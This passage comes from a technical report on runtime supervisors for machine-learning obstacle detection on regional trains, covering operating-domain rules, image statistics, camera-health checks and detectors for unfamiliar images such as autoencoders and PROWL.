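Safety engineers reuse a few standard arrangements of components, called patterns. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) examines how using machine learning in a component affects established patterns. In a single-channel design, the component's output goes straight to the control system. An active-monitor design adds a monitor that can shut down the working channel, and a backup design has a second channel ready to take over. The supervised camera is an active-monitor design, and a train that can switch to a LiDAR-based detector at reduced speed also has a backup.

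Agirre, Yarza and Abella built a reference architecture for AI in safety-critical machines and applied it to three patterns, each of which meets more safety requirements than the one before. They ran these on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the processor family that SAFEXPLAIN chose. They drew partly on E-gas, a car-industry concept for electronic throttles in which one layer of software calculates the throttle command, another checks the command, and a third checks the processor that both run on. On a train, the corresponding layers would be the perception component, the supervisor and the diagnostics.

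How strict a pattern has to be depends on the network's role. CORDIS distinguishes networks that supply complementary safety information, networks that intervene in managing safety, and networks that carry out the safety function themselves. If a train monitors the track with only a camera and a neural network, the network carries out the safety function. SAFEXPLAIN's Core Demo, a small demonstrator of the whole platform, covers an easier case, where the AI influences a decision but doesn't determine it alone. Success in that demo is weak evidence for how well the platform would work on a train with no other way to detect a person.

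The space partner, the Italian company AIKO, worked on a case in which a spacecraft uses a camera to approach another satellite. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a live demonstration of "Safety Pattern 2", which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. The presenters added sensor noise, delayed some frames and disturbed the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, including the delayed frames, which pose the same problem on a train. But AIKO gives no number of trials or rate of false rejections, and the presenters knew in advance which faults they would inject.

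Ikerlan's railway case is the closest to the regional train. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a system that detects people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors and estimates their positions, to keep the train from hitting obstacles or injuring passengers. In *HPC Platform for Railway Safety-Critical Functionalities Based on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study by CAF, Ikerlan and others, a network already detected people boarding or leaving and managed the commands to open and close the doors.

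The two functions could share the seven nodes but would need different limits. At the doors, people are a few metres from the camera and the train is standing still, so stopping distance does not matter and rejection only delays departure. When the train is running at 120 km/h, people on the track are small in the image, and rejection can mean braking between stations.

SAFEXPLAIN appears to have published no performance figures for the railway case, such as detection rates, false or missed rejections, or timings. In July 2025, BSC promised final demonstrators for space, cars and rail that September. The car demonstrator was released with a code repository and 14.5 GB of files, but there seems to be no equivalent release for rail. None of the deliverables or papers in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* has a title that suggests railway results. The middleware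 package does include a "toy" railway example, and exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) lists situations for testing a railway system.

Even the railway example's task is uncertain. According to BSC's announcement, the Core Demo's rail case helps to detect anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics, which is a different task from finding people on the track. Ikerlan also planned to simulate the inputs and outputs of its algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment. Simulation is a sensible way to test whether messages reach the right nodes in time, but it cannot show how often a real camera and network miss a person. For now, SAFEXPLAIN offers railways a software structure rather than evidence that a supervisor works on a train.

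### Checks before and after inference

An input check needs only the frame and the train's other data, so it can detect a problem such as mud covering the lens before the network has produced anything. An output check has to wait for the network's detections because it examines them. CLEARSY (2026), for example, uses a network to find the rails and then checks whether the two detected lines fit the standard gauge of 1,435 mm. Some detectors for unfamiliar images also have to wait, because they use values from inside the network.

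Output checks cannot catch missed detections, which are the errors that matter most. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a monitor for a Thales shunting train that checks the signs its perception system has recognised. The monitor can give strong confidence that a recognised sign is correct. For signs the system misses, the project has to rely on other measures, such as a thorough description of the environment and systematic test cases. An output check also cannot catch people on the track whom the system misses, so it cannot replace the input checks.

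Input checks can run in series with inference, so that the network starts only after they pass, or in parallel with it. If input checks take 30 ms, inference 100 ms and output checks 10 ms, the delay is 30 + 100 + 10 = 140 ms in series and max(30, 100) + 10 = 110 ms in parallel. At 120 km/h, a train travels 1 m in the extra 30 ms, which hardly matters when choosing between the two.

Computing capacity matters more, because if a new frame arrives every 100 ms, a single processor that needs 140 ms per frame falls further behind with each one. Running the checks in parallel does not help if they compete with the network for the same processor, and Zeller lists the added computing load as a challenge of runtime monitoring. Task order can also make a large difference. Lee and colleagues cite a priority scheme for ROS 2 that cut the delay of safety-critical tasks by up to 91%.

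The series arrangement saves computation when a frame fails, and a supervisor that hangs blocks the frame instead of letting it through unchecked. In the parallel arrangement, the decision function has to wait for both the detections and the verdict for the same frame, and a programming error could let it act on the detections alone. Kaakai and Raffi nevertheless run their monitor in parallel with the model and use a controller to combine the verdict with the model's output.

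For obstacle detection, running the supervisor and the network in parallel is better than running them in series, because an output can be useful even when the supervisor rejects the frame. If the network detects a person in fog too thick for the ODD, the train should brake for that person. In series, the software would have discarded the frame before the network could find anyone. The decision function should therefore brake for detections from rejected frames, but it must never treat an empty list from a rejected frame as proof of a clear track. The train will sometimes brake for things that are not there as a result.

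### Failures that affect both supervisor and model

A supervisor is of little use if it fails whenever the model does. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that, under safety standards, engineers can treat the machine-learning component as not safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent of it and is developed to the full safety level instead. To show independence, they have to analyse both common causes, which disable the two together, and cascading failures, in which one makes the other fail. Even perfect independence would not justify treating a train's camera network as not safety-related, because the monitor would have to catch every dangerous failure, and a supervisor cannot catch the network overlooking someone in an ordinary, sunny frame.

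Let *p* be the probability that the model misses a person, *c* the share of those misses whose cause also defeats the supervisor, and *q* the probability that the supervisor fails to reject the frame in the remaining misses. The probability that both fail is then *p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]. Suppose, for example, that *p* = 1% and *q* = 10%. If the model and supervisor share no causes of failure, both fail for 1 person in 1,000. If *c* = 20%, both fail for 2.8 people in 1,000. Reducing *q* to 1% only lowers this to about 2.1, because the shared causes alone account for 2. Beyond a certain point, money is therefore better spent on removing shared causes than on refining the supervisor.

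A thin, even film on the camera lens can hide a distant person from the network while leaving the frame's average brightness normal, so the frame passes a brightness check. The supervisor has to judge the same frame the network used, so it always depends partly on the camera, but it can compare that frame with data from another source, such as a visibility sensor or LiDAR. Zeller's project combined a camera, LiDAR and a map, and used detectors with and without AI on dissimilar data paths. A second sensor adds hardware to buy, clean and calibrate, and causes more false rejections when it is faulty and disagrees with a working camera. Fog also weakens LiDAR, so a second sensor removes only some of the shared causes of failure.

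If the supervisor and the network run on one processor, a crash or a power fault can stop both. A hypervisor, software that keeps programs in separate compartments, is a cheap remedy. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts the learning components in a "rich domain" and the critical functions in a protected "safe domain", where a monitor can switch to a simpler controller. This arrangement handled unsafe AI behaviour on a laboratory pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a LiDAR, but both compartments still depend on the same chip.

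Extra hardware gives stronger separation. NVIDIA equips its IGX Thor computer with a safety processor that has its own power rail and clocks, and adds an independent microcontroller on another board to monitor faults. Timers and simple limits could run there, but a supervisor that is itself a large neural network would probably have to stay on the main processor. Separate computers also cost money to buy and maintain, so railways are under pressure to share hardware. Europe's Rail's *D36.4* (2026) describes a laboratory demonstrator that hosts onboard applications up to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, on the same modular platform as services with no safety role, with the aim of reducing lifetime costs while maintaining safety.

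The nodes may also share a data network. The regional train's uncompressed colour frames amount to about 2.1 gigabits a second, while a verdict takes a few dozen bytes. Lee and colleagues warn that a network interface can put large frames ahead of small ones without the middleware detecting it. A late rejection would then reach the decision function after the train had acted on the previous acceptance. A separate link for verdicts prevents this but adds cabling and another connection to test.

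A detector for unfamiliar images is designed to use the model's training data as its reference for what is familiar. Sharing this data does no harm when the detector flags snow that the data doesn't include, but it becomes a problem when the labels are wrong. If the labellers overlooked distant figures in crowds, the model learns to classify such scenes as empty, and a supervisor trained on the same labels to predict the model's errors learns to treat "empty" as correct.

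Morikawa and Matsubara recommend that redundant networks differ in input type, model design, training data and development team, and suggest using at least three. This means paying for data collection, labelling and testing several times, and railway data are scarce. BSC's *Safexplain* offers a cheaper option, software that runs AI models redundantly and with deliberate differences, so that a single hardware fault or misprediction is less likely to cause a failure. It needs no additional hardware, but it takes computing time. If one inference takes 100 ms, running a second on the same processor halves the rate to five frames a second, and the train travels 6.7 m between results. Two very different networks can still both miss a child who appears only 24 pixels tall.

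## Checks on operating conditions and image statistics

A second neural network used as a supervisor takes a lot of computation and may overlook the same people as the first. The checks that need the least computation use no neural network. Some apply written rules to data from outside the image, such as the train's speed and position. Others calculate a few numbers from the frame, such as its average brightness, and compare them with limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests such checks on a camera system for landing aircraft, classifies both as ways of monitoring the ODD.

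### Rules for speed, position, time and weather

A train stays on its track, so its position is little more than a distance along a known line. Software can look up that distance in a digital map, which safe.trAIn (2025) lists among the components that GoA 3 and 4 add to a GoA 2 train. The map shows whether a tunnel or level crossing lies ahead and which way the track points. Given the date and time, the software can also work out where the sun is relative to the camera.

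For the regional train, three rules might look like this, with illustrative values:

```
SPEED     pass if speed <= 95 km/h near a station or level crossing,
          or speed <= 120 km/h elsewhere

TUNNEL    pass if no tunnel lies within the next 540 m

LOW SUN   fail if the sun is less than 10° above the horizon
          and within 15° of the direction of the track
```

The low-sun rule predicts glare before it reaches the lens, which a check on the current frame cannot do. But it rejects good frames on cloudy evenings, so a railway might combine the rule with a light sensor. A single rule can also cover a combination of conditions, such as low sun in rain.

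*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes how to generate such rules automatically from an ODD description. For a drone that searches for people with a camera, an engineer enters an altitude range of 20 to 50 m, with warnings at 25 and 45 m. A program translates each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. The same rules can first check recorded journeys and later run on board. The researchers tried the rules on logs from real drone flights and on simulated flights in which a script steered an airliner outside its limits.

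The drone's log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD gave it in metres above the ground, so a person still had to match the two names for altitude, convert the units and add the height of the ground. This changed the limits from 20 and 50 m to 200 and 230 m. A mistake at this step produces a rule that looks right but checks the wrong condition. For example, if software compared the train's speed limit of 120 with a speed in metres per second, the rule would pass anything up to 432 km/h.

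### Missing and uncertain readings

If the rain sensor stops responding, the rain rule can neither pass nor fail. Rules therefore need a third result, "unknown", which also applies when a reading is too old. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that if a sensor is absent or has failed, the ODD cannot be determined and the machine-learning component cannot be used safely. The supervisor should then reject, as it already does when a whole report is missing. However, a rule can sometimes pass despite an unknown reading. For example, if the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, the low-sun rule passes even if the direction of the track is unknown.

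Each additional reading that the rules require makes the train slightly less available. If eight rules each depend on a different reading, and each reading is independently available 99.9% of the time, at least one is missing 1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8% of the time. In an 18-hour day, that is about nine minutes without usable camera perception. Duplicating the least reliable sensor may be worth the cost.

Readings also contain errors. Suppose the limit on visibility is 1,500 m, the sensor shows 1,600 m, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 m. If all visibilities were equally likely before the reading, there is a 16% chance that the true visibility is below the limit. To keep that chance under 5%, the rule should accept only readings above about 1,665 m. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) applies this idea to forecasts, estimating the probability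 that a car will leave its ODD several time steps ahead. It uses one threshold for a warning and a higher one for a critical alert. The regional train takes about 31 seconds to stop from 120 km/h, so its forecast would have to cover at least that long.

Sensors cannot directly measure some ODD terms, such as "light rain". Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe an ODD language that defines this term by droplet size and rainfall rate, which sensors can measure. They also suggest taking weather information from outside sources. This is useful for storms, but a weather station 15 km away cannot detect fog in a railway cutting.

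### Why rules are easier to verify

Eight rules with three possible results each give 6,561 combinations, and a computer can run them all in less than a second. Engineers can also test each rule just below, at and just above its limit. They cannot test a neural network this completely, because its input is millions of pixel values and its behaviour depends on learned weights that nobody can read as rules.

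In *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz (2017) argue that simple written rules suit safety certification because assessors often review the code. A reviewer can trace a rule about overexposure back to the hazard it addresses, which is a person not showing up in the image. Their argument is plausible, but the study did not check it with any certification authority. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) leave neural detectors out of their method because they would need their own safety assurance and even their own ODD.

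Verification of this kind shows that the software applies the limit correctly. It does not show that the limit itself suits the perception component.

### Four measurements of a frame

Image statistics need a little more calculation than a speed limit, but they are still ordinary arithmetic. Let a frame have *N* pixels, and let *g* be a pixel's grey value, from 0 for black to 255 for white. DLR's researchers use four properties, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

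- Brightness is the average grey value, *B* = Σ*g* / (255*N*).
- Saturation is the average strength of colour. A pixel's saturation is *s* = (max − min)/max, where max and min are the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values, and the frame's saturation is *S* = Σ*s* / *N*. A grey pixel has *s* = 0.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*, then *H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*) / 8. A uniform grey frame has an entropy of 0, and a frame that contains all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 1.
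- The amount of edges is the share of pixels where the grey value changes abruptly. A Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, for example by adding the four adjacent grey values and subtracting 4*g*. The amount of edges *E* is the share of pixels for which the size of the result is at least 25.

The usual effects of poor conditions differ between the four:

| Condition | Brightness | Saturation | Entropy | Edges |
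|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog by day | Similar or higher | Lower | Lower | Much lower |
| Glare from a low sun | Higher, unless the camera shortens its exposure | Lower in washed-out areas | Usually lower | Lower in washed-out areas |
| Darkness | Lower | Unreliable, because noise tints dark pixels | Lower | Lower, though noise can add false edges |
| Blur | Same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Much lower |
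| Mud on part of the lens | Usually lower | Depends on the mud | Usually lower | Lower in the covered area |
| Thin film on the lens | Similar | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Lower |

Blur barely affects entropy because entropy depends only on how often each grey value occurs, not where. Shuffling all the pixels in a frame would leave its entropy unchanged.

All four are averages over the whole frame, so they can miss a small but serious fault. If glare turns 2% of a frame completely white and the rest has an average grey value of 110, the overall average rises only to 113. That is well inside the regional train's limits of 60 to 200, although the white patch could hide a distant person. Ingibergsson and colleagues have a better rule for this case, which measures the area of the largest connected patch of pixels brighter than 245, or darker than 10 for a covered lens.

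### The air taxi study

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of both kinds of check at DLR. A drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad, and a small neural network was used to detect people in images from the drone's downward-facing camera. The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and marked areas of an airfield. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

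In October 2022 they made twelve flights, all but one of them over mannequins. On several flights they deliberately broke the limits by flying at 10 or 80 m, flying at 15 m/s, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly selected images from the 6,993 recorded and compared the network's detections with the 684 labelled objects. Across these images, precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 0.74, and recall, the share of labelled objects that the network found, was 0.51. In the images that satisfied the flight rules, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

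This is strong evidence that simple rules can remove frames on which a network performs badly, but the size of the gain depends on how often and how badly the flights broke the limits. A train that normally keeps to its speed limit and surveyed line would gain much less from the corresponding rules. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins in the frames the rules accepted, and these count as missed rejections.

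These figures don't involve image statistics, which the team tested separately on a flight with three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights, but the amount of edges was far lower, at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any limit between those values would have separated the images perfectly. But three layers of tape are a severe fault, and the tests took place over a plain airfield. A thin film of dirt would probably give values much closer to normal.

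Normal values also vary more on a railway. A frame full of trees, ballast and overhead wires has many edges even when it is slightly blurred, while a sharp frame of a snow-covered field has few. The train has two advantages that the drone lacked. The rails are in almost every frame at roughly known positions, so software can use them as a test pattern for measuring sharpness. The train also passes the same places every day, so software can compare a frame with earlier ones from the same spot, provided someone updates the reference frames as the seasons change.

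The choice of properties is also an open question. DLR's team picked its four after interviewing experts in machine perception. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) instead describes a selection process, and reports that a monitor using the selected properties can filter out images that break the ODD's limits or fall outside the model scope. A railway would have to repeat such a process with its own camera and network.

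### Cut-offs and false rejections

Once engineers have chosen a property, they need a cut-off. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set the limits directly, allowing the piece in the image to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 mm. This works when people control how the picture is taken. For an outdoor camera, experts can set limits that exclude obviously dark or blurred frames, but they would struggle to name the lowest entropy a normal frame can have.

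Torens and colleagues therefore also derive limits from the training images. They calculate each property for every image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values. They choose a quantile, the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, as the limit. For example, if brightness in the training images averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.08, about 1% of the fitted distribution lies below 0.27, and a frame darker than that counts as out-of-distribution. Brightness also needs an upper limit, so a total allowance of 1% would leave 0.5% at each end.

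The paper describes the method but does not recommend a quantile, because the right value depends on what the operator can tolerate. A stricter cut-off removes more bad frames but makes the detector unavailable more often.

The false rejection rate depends on the number of properties checked as well as the cut-off for each. If four checks each reject 1% of normal frames, and their rejections are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. At 2% each, they reject 7.8%. At ten frames a second, 3.9% is about 1,400 false rejections an hour. These would probably come in runs, because successive frames look alike. For example, frames from a shaded cutting might fail the brightness check for twenty seconds. Requiring several failures in a row would remove brief glitches but not these runs.

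Correlation between the properties reduces the total share of normal frames rejected. If each check rejected 1% of normal frames, and entropy and edges always rejected the same ones, the four checks would behave like three and together reject 3.0%. If all four always rejected the same frames, the total would be 1%. It can never exceed 4%, the sum of the individual rates, so independence is close to the worst case. But if two checks usually fail together, the second detects few bad frames that the first misses.

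To guarantee a total of at most 1%, engineers can therefore allow each property 0.25%, however the properties are correlated. Finding enough data to set these cut-offs is difficult. In a set the size of the Dutch trial's 8,835 training images, only about 22 would lie beyond a 0.25% cut-off, and they might all come from the same gloomy afternoon. Fitting a curve to the data gives a smoother estimate, but the curve's extreme ends depend on the shape engineers assume for it.

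A distant person fills very little of the frame, so it makes sense to calculate the statistics separately for the area around the track. But each added region adds checks, which reject more normal frames, so a few well-chosen regions are better than a fine grid. Checking four properties in each of nine regions takes 36 checks. If each check rejects 1% of normal frames and the checks are independent, together they reject 30%.

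### Checking the properties together

Separate cut-offs also ignore how properties relate to each other. In normal frames, for instance, entropy and edges may rise and fall together, because detailed scenes tend to have more of both. A blurred frame of a detailed scene breaks this pattern because its entropy stays high while its edges disappear, yet each value might still be normal on its own.

Torens and colleagues propose the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose. It measures how far a frame is from the average, accounting for how much each property varies and how the properties are correlated. The squared distance is *D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**), where **x** holds the frame's properties, **μ** holds their averages and **Σ** is their covariance matrix, which records the variation and correlations.

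For two properties measured in standard deviations from their averages, *z*₁ and *z*₂, with correlation *ρ*, this becomes:

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose entropy and edges follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Separate checks that each reject 1% of normal frames have cut-offs at 2.6 standard deviations above and below the average. A frame with both properties 2 standard deviations above average passes both checks, and so does a blurred frame with entropy 2 above and edges 2 below. In the joint check, the first frame has *D*² = 4.2 and the blurred frame has *D*² = 80. The cut-off for rejecting 1% of normal frames is 9.2, so the joint check rejects only the blurred frame. Engineers also have only one false-rejection rate to set.

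The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal frames form a single cloud. If a railway permits both bright daylight and well-lit stations at night, the frames may form two clouds, and frames that fall in the empty space between them can pass as normal. Christensen and colleagues address this problem by building the permitted region around individual recorded samples. Using flight data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they compared this method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. They excluded one region of flight conditions and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of these points and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied examples from the excluded region.

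These figures come from measurements of aircraft motion, so they do not transfer to camera images, but they show how much a crude boundary can let through. The tighter boundary can also reject valid points. In a broader test on the same system, with a cut-off meant to exclude 10% of normal samples, the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known domain. The recorded flights had not covered large parts of that domain.

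Christensen and colleagues set this cut-off with held-out samples, and a railway could do the same with held-out normal frames. With 999 frames and an allowance of 1%, the cut-off would be the tenth-lowest score. The allowance then holds on average for new frames, as long as they come from the same mix of conditions, so it might not hold in November if the cut-off was set with frames from July. The method also learns whatever the data contain, so if the lens was dirty on many of the recording days, a dirty lens counts as normal.

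### Camera-health checks

Many of the same statistics can reveal a faulty camera. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a commercial monitor that first records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour, then watches for departures from them. It can detect a blocked or fogged lens, lost focus, abnormal exposure, and lost or corrupted video. Every camera starts as untrusted and becomes trusted only after a sustained run of healthy frames. A fault must also persist before the monitor changes its assessment, so that brief glitches do not switch it back and forth.

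NVIDIA tells users to record a new reference for normal images whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes. A moving train's scene changes constantly, so its reference would have to cover the whole line or vary with position. A single reference for the whole line is simpler but has wider limits, so images from a partly fogged lens in a bright station could look as normal as those from a clean lens in a dull cutting.

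Published results for simple health rules need careful reading, because a rule can score well without detecting bad images. Ingibergsson and colleagues tested theirs on 406 hand-labelled images from a camera on a farm machine. The best rule for sharpness used the share of pixels that fell within the image's most common range of grey values. It rated the image bad if the share was above 51% and good if it was below 11%, with a warning in between. The rule reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.991 out of 1, although the scoring was lenient on near misses. But only 58 of the images were badly blurred, so a rule that passed every image would have scored about 0.923, the same as the filter rule designed to detect blur.

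A frozen picture is easier to detect on a train than on a farm machine, because the train measures its speed. If it is moving at 60 km/h and the image does not change, the camera has failed. The same comparison can find dirt, which stays in one place on the image while the scenery moves past. This works quickly near the edges of the frame but slowly in the centre. At 120 km/h, an object 540 m ahead and two metres to one side of the camera shifts by only a quarter of a pixel between frames, or about three pixels in a second. The software therefore needs several seconds of images to tell a speck on the lens from a distant object beside the track, and the train travels 33 m every second.

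## Learned detectors for unfamiliar images

On a sunny day, a cow on the track hardly changes a frame's brightness or entropy, and nobody could write a rule for every object that might end up on a railway. Engineers can instead train a detector on a large set of normal frames, without any pictures of cows. The detector calculates how much each new frame, or each part of one, differs from the normal frames, and the engineers set the threshold above which the difference is too large.

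### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train both on normal images to make the rebuilt image *x̂* as close as possible to the original *x*. A simple measure of the difference is the average squared error over all *N* pixel values, *e* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²/*N*. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the network relies on regularities in the training images, such as rails that converge over evenly spaced sleepers. If a frame contains a cow, the network tends to rebuild the track but smear the cow, which raises the error. The detector flags any image whose error exceeds a threshold, which engineers set using normal images kept out of training.

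Two railway systems check only the track for anomalies. *Anomaly Detection on the Rail Lines Using Semantic Segmentation and Self-supervised Learning* (2021) uses one network to find the rails and then an autoencoder to look for anything abnormal there. The first network's outlines had a mean intersection over union (IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) of 52.78% with the correct ones. With so little overlap, an obstacle could easily fall outside the region that the autoencoder examines. *VADAR* (2023) looks for damaged rails and foreign objects on the trackbed in monochrome images from a train. It uses three autoencoders, a segmentation network and a one-class classifier, which learns the limits of a single normal class.

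This method can fail because training rewards good copies of normal images but does nothing to ensure bad copies of unfamiliar ones. If the list of numbers is long enough, the network may copy an unfamiliar object such as a cow quite well, but if the list is too short, the network blurs ordinary ballast. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* that reconstruction methods tend to raise false alarms in complex or repetitive textures, and ballast is both. Fog can go undetected because a fogged frame contains little detail to copy wrongly, so its error can be lower than that of a clear frame.

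### Distance in feature space

A network that recognises objects first turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content usually have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new frame lies from the training frames in this feature space. The Mahalanobis distance works here as it does for brightness and similar statistics, except that engineers usually calculate it separately for each familiar class *c*:

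*D_c*² = (**z** − **μ***_c*)ᵀ **Σ***_c*⁻¹ (**z** − **μ***_c*)

Here **z** is the frame's feature vector, and **μ***_c* and **Σ***_c* are the mean feature vector and covariance matrix of class *c*. The frame's score is its distance to the nearest class.

Suppose a network produces only two features, and their values centre on (2, 6) for familiar frames of open track and (8, 3) for familiar frames of stations. In both classes the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.5, with no correlation. If the features follow bell curves, a threshold of *D*² = 9.2 rejects 1% of the frames in a class. A frame at (3, 6.5) has a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from open track, so the detector accepts it. A frame at (5, 4.5) has a squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18 from both classes, so the detector rejects it. A detector that fitted a single cloud to equal numbers of frames from both classes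 would accept this frame, because the cloud's centre would be (5, 4.5).

Real networks produce hundreds of features. With 400, each covariance matrix has 80,200 different entries to estimate, so setting the threshold with held-out frames is safer than trusting a bell curve. Engineers can also avoid the bell curve by using nearest-neighbour methods, which measure the distance to the closest training images, or methods that store features as templates, both listed in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement* (2025). These methods need more memory because the detector has to store features, which it then searches for every frame.

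A railway can't choose a detector by its general reputation, because the better method, and the size of its advantage, can depend on the images. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) quotes results from a standard benchmark. They use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. In a test with six familiar classes of small everyday photographs, the nearest-neighbour method scored 86.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. In one test with handwritten digits, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 98.0% against 96.5%.

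Any distance also depends on what the features record. Orglmeister and colleagues point out that a network trained only to tell known classes apart may lack the features that reveal unknown ones. For example, a network can separate people from trains without being able to distinguish a fallen tree from a bush. If the supervisor reuses the perception component's features, the two also share failures, because both will miss a person who leaves no trace in those features.

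### The railway prototype autoencoder

Orglmeister and colleagues at Deutsche Bahn and the Technical University of Berlin designed a variational autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images. Its encoder turns each image into a small bell-shaped distribution in feature space instead of a single point. The network also learns prototypes, points in that space that each represent a typical member of a class. An image counts as familiar only if it lies close enough to a prototype and the decoder can rebuild it well.

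These two conditions pull against each other during training. The network has to draw familiar images towards their prototypes so that the familiar region stays compact. But if it draws them in too strongly, all images of people collapse onto one point, and the decoder can no longer rebuild one person differently from another. The paper's solution is an "enclosing restriction", which holds images inside a region but leaves them fairly free within it. If *d_k* is the distance from an image to the nearest prototype of class *k*, the restriction loss is

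*L*_cls = −log *P*(correct class), where *P*(*k*) = exp(*l_k*) / Σ*_j* exp(*l_j*) and *l_k* = −(*d_k*/*α*)^*β*

The parameter *α* sets the width of the region and *β* its shape. Both were 2 in every experiment, so *l_k* = −*d_k*²/4. This curve is flat near the prototype and steepens with distance. Its slope at a distance of 4 is forty times its slope at 0.1.

The full training loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

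*L* = *w*_cls *L*_cls + *w*_KL *L*_KL + *w*_rec *L*_rec + *w*_orth *L*_orth

*L*_KL keeps the images of a class in a bell-shaped distribution around their prototype. *L*_rec measures the reconstruction error with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity from another pre-trained network. *L*_orth keeps the prototypes within a class distinct, but it had no effect here because the team used only one per class.

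For the railway test, the team took video from a camera on a commuter train in normal operation. Software detected possible objects and sorted them into people and trains, and human reviewers checked the results. This produced 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of false detections, called "non-objects". Each image was cut out and scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. The team used 60% of the images of people and trains for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, and kept all the non-objects for testing.

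The new network was compared with ten baselines. MSP and MaxLogit use the classifier's confidence, while Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours use feature distances. ReAct limits extreme values inside the network, and ViM detects features that fit none of the usual patterns. Dropout and Deep Ensemble compare several predictions for the same image. PixMix mixes fractals into the training images, and ARPL trains with artificial examples that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them. The new network reached an AUROC of 87.9% when it combined the reconstruction error with a ratio of distances to the prototypes, and 88.8% when it combined the error with the highest class probability. PixMix was the best baseline, and ViM and nearest neighbours also did well.

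The class probability is an odd measure of familiarity. An image at distances of 1 and 3 from the two prototypes gets a probability of 88%, while one at distances of 9 and 10 gets 99%, even though it is far from both. The measure works only if unfamiliar images fall between the prototypes, as most did in another of the paper's tests, or if the reconstruction error catches those that don't.

A detector with an AUROC of 88.8% can also miss most non-objects. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real people and trains would catch only about 27% of the non-objects. The team attributes the network's good result partly to the data, which show people and trains from similar angles with little variation in weather or light. On more varied benchmarks, the network did much worse, scoring 65.3% in one test. It would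 probably need a new evaluation for each season.

The test also covered only one kind of error, since the non-objects were all things that software had wrongly proposed as people or trains. The detector could therefore help prevent needless braking, but like other output checks, it cannot find a person whom the software never proposed. It could also do harm if the train discarded every unfamiliar detection. If the perception component labelled a cow as a person, for example, the cow would look unlike both people and trains, so the train would ignore it.

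### PROWL: comparing patches with prototypes

Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues developed PROWL ("prototype-based OOD detection without labels") in the safe.trAIn project to find unknown objects anywhere in a frame (*Finding Dino*, 2024). It needs no training on railway images, but it does need a few outlined examples of each known class.

Its features come from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that its developers trained on 142 million images without labels. PROWL then works in four steps:

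1. An expert lists the object classes that belong to the ODD. For each class, PROWL takes 5 to 20 outlined examples and averages DINOv2's features within each outline. Every average becomes a prototype.
2. For each pixel of a new frame, PROWL finds the prototype with the most similar features. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. The highest similarity is *v*.
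3. PROWL rescales the values within the frame to *w* = 1 − (*v* − *v*_min)/(*v*_max − *v*_min), and marks a pixel as unknown if *w* exceeds 0.55.
4. A second network, CutLER, outlines everything that looks like an object, whatever its class. If most pixels inside an outline are unknown, PROWL marks the whole object as unknown.

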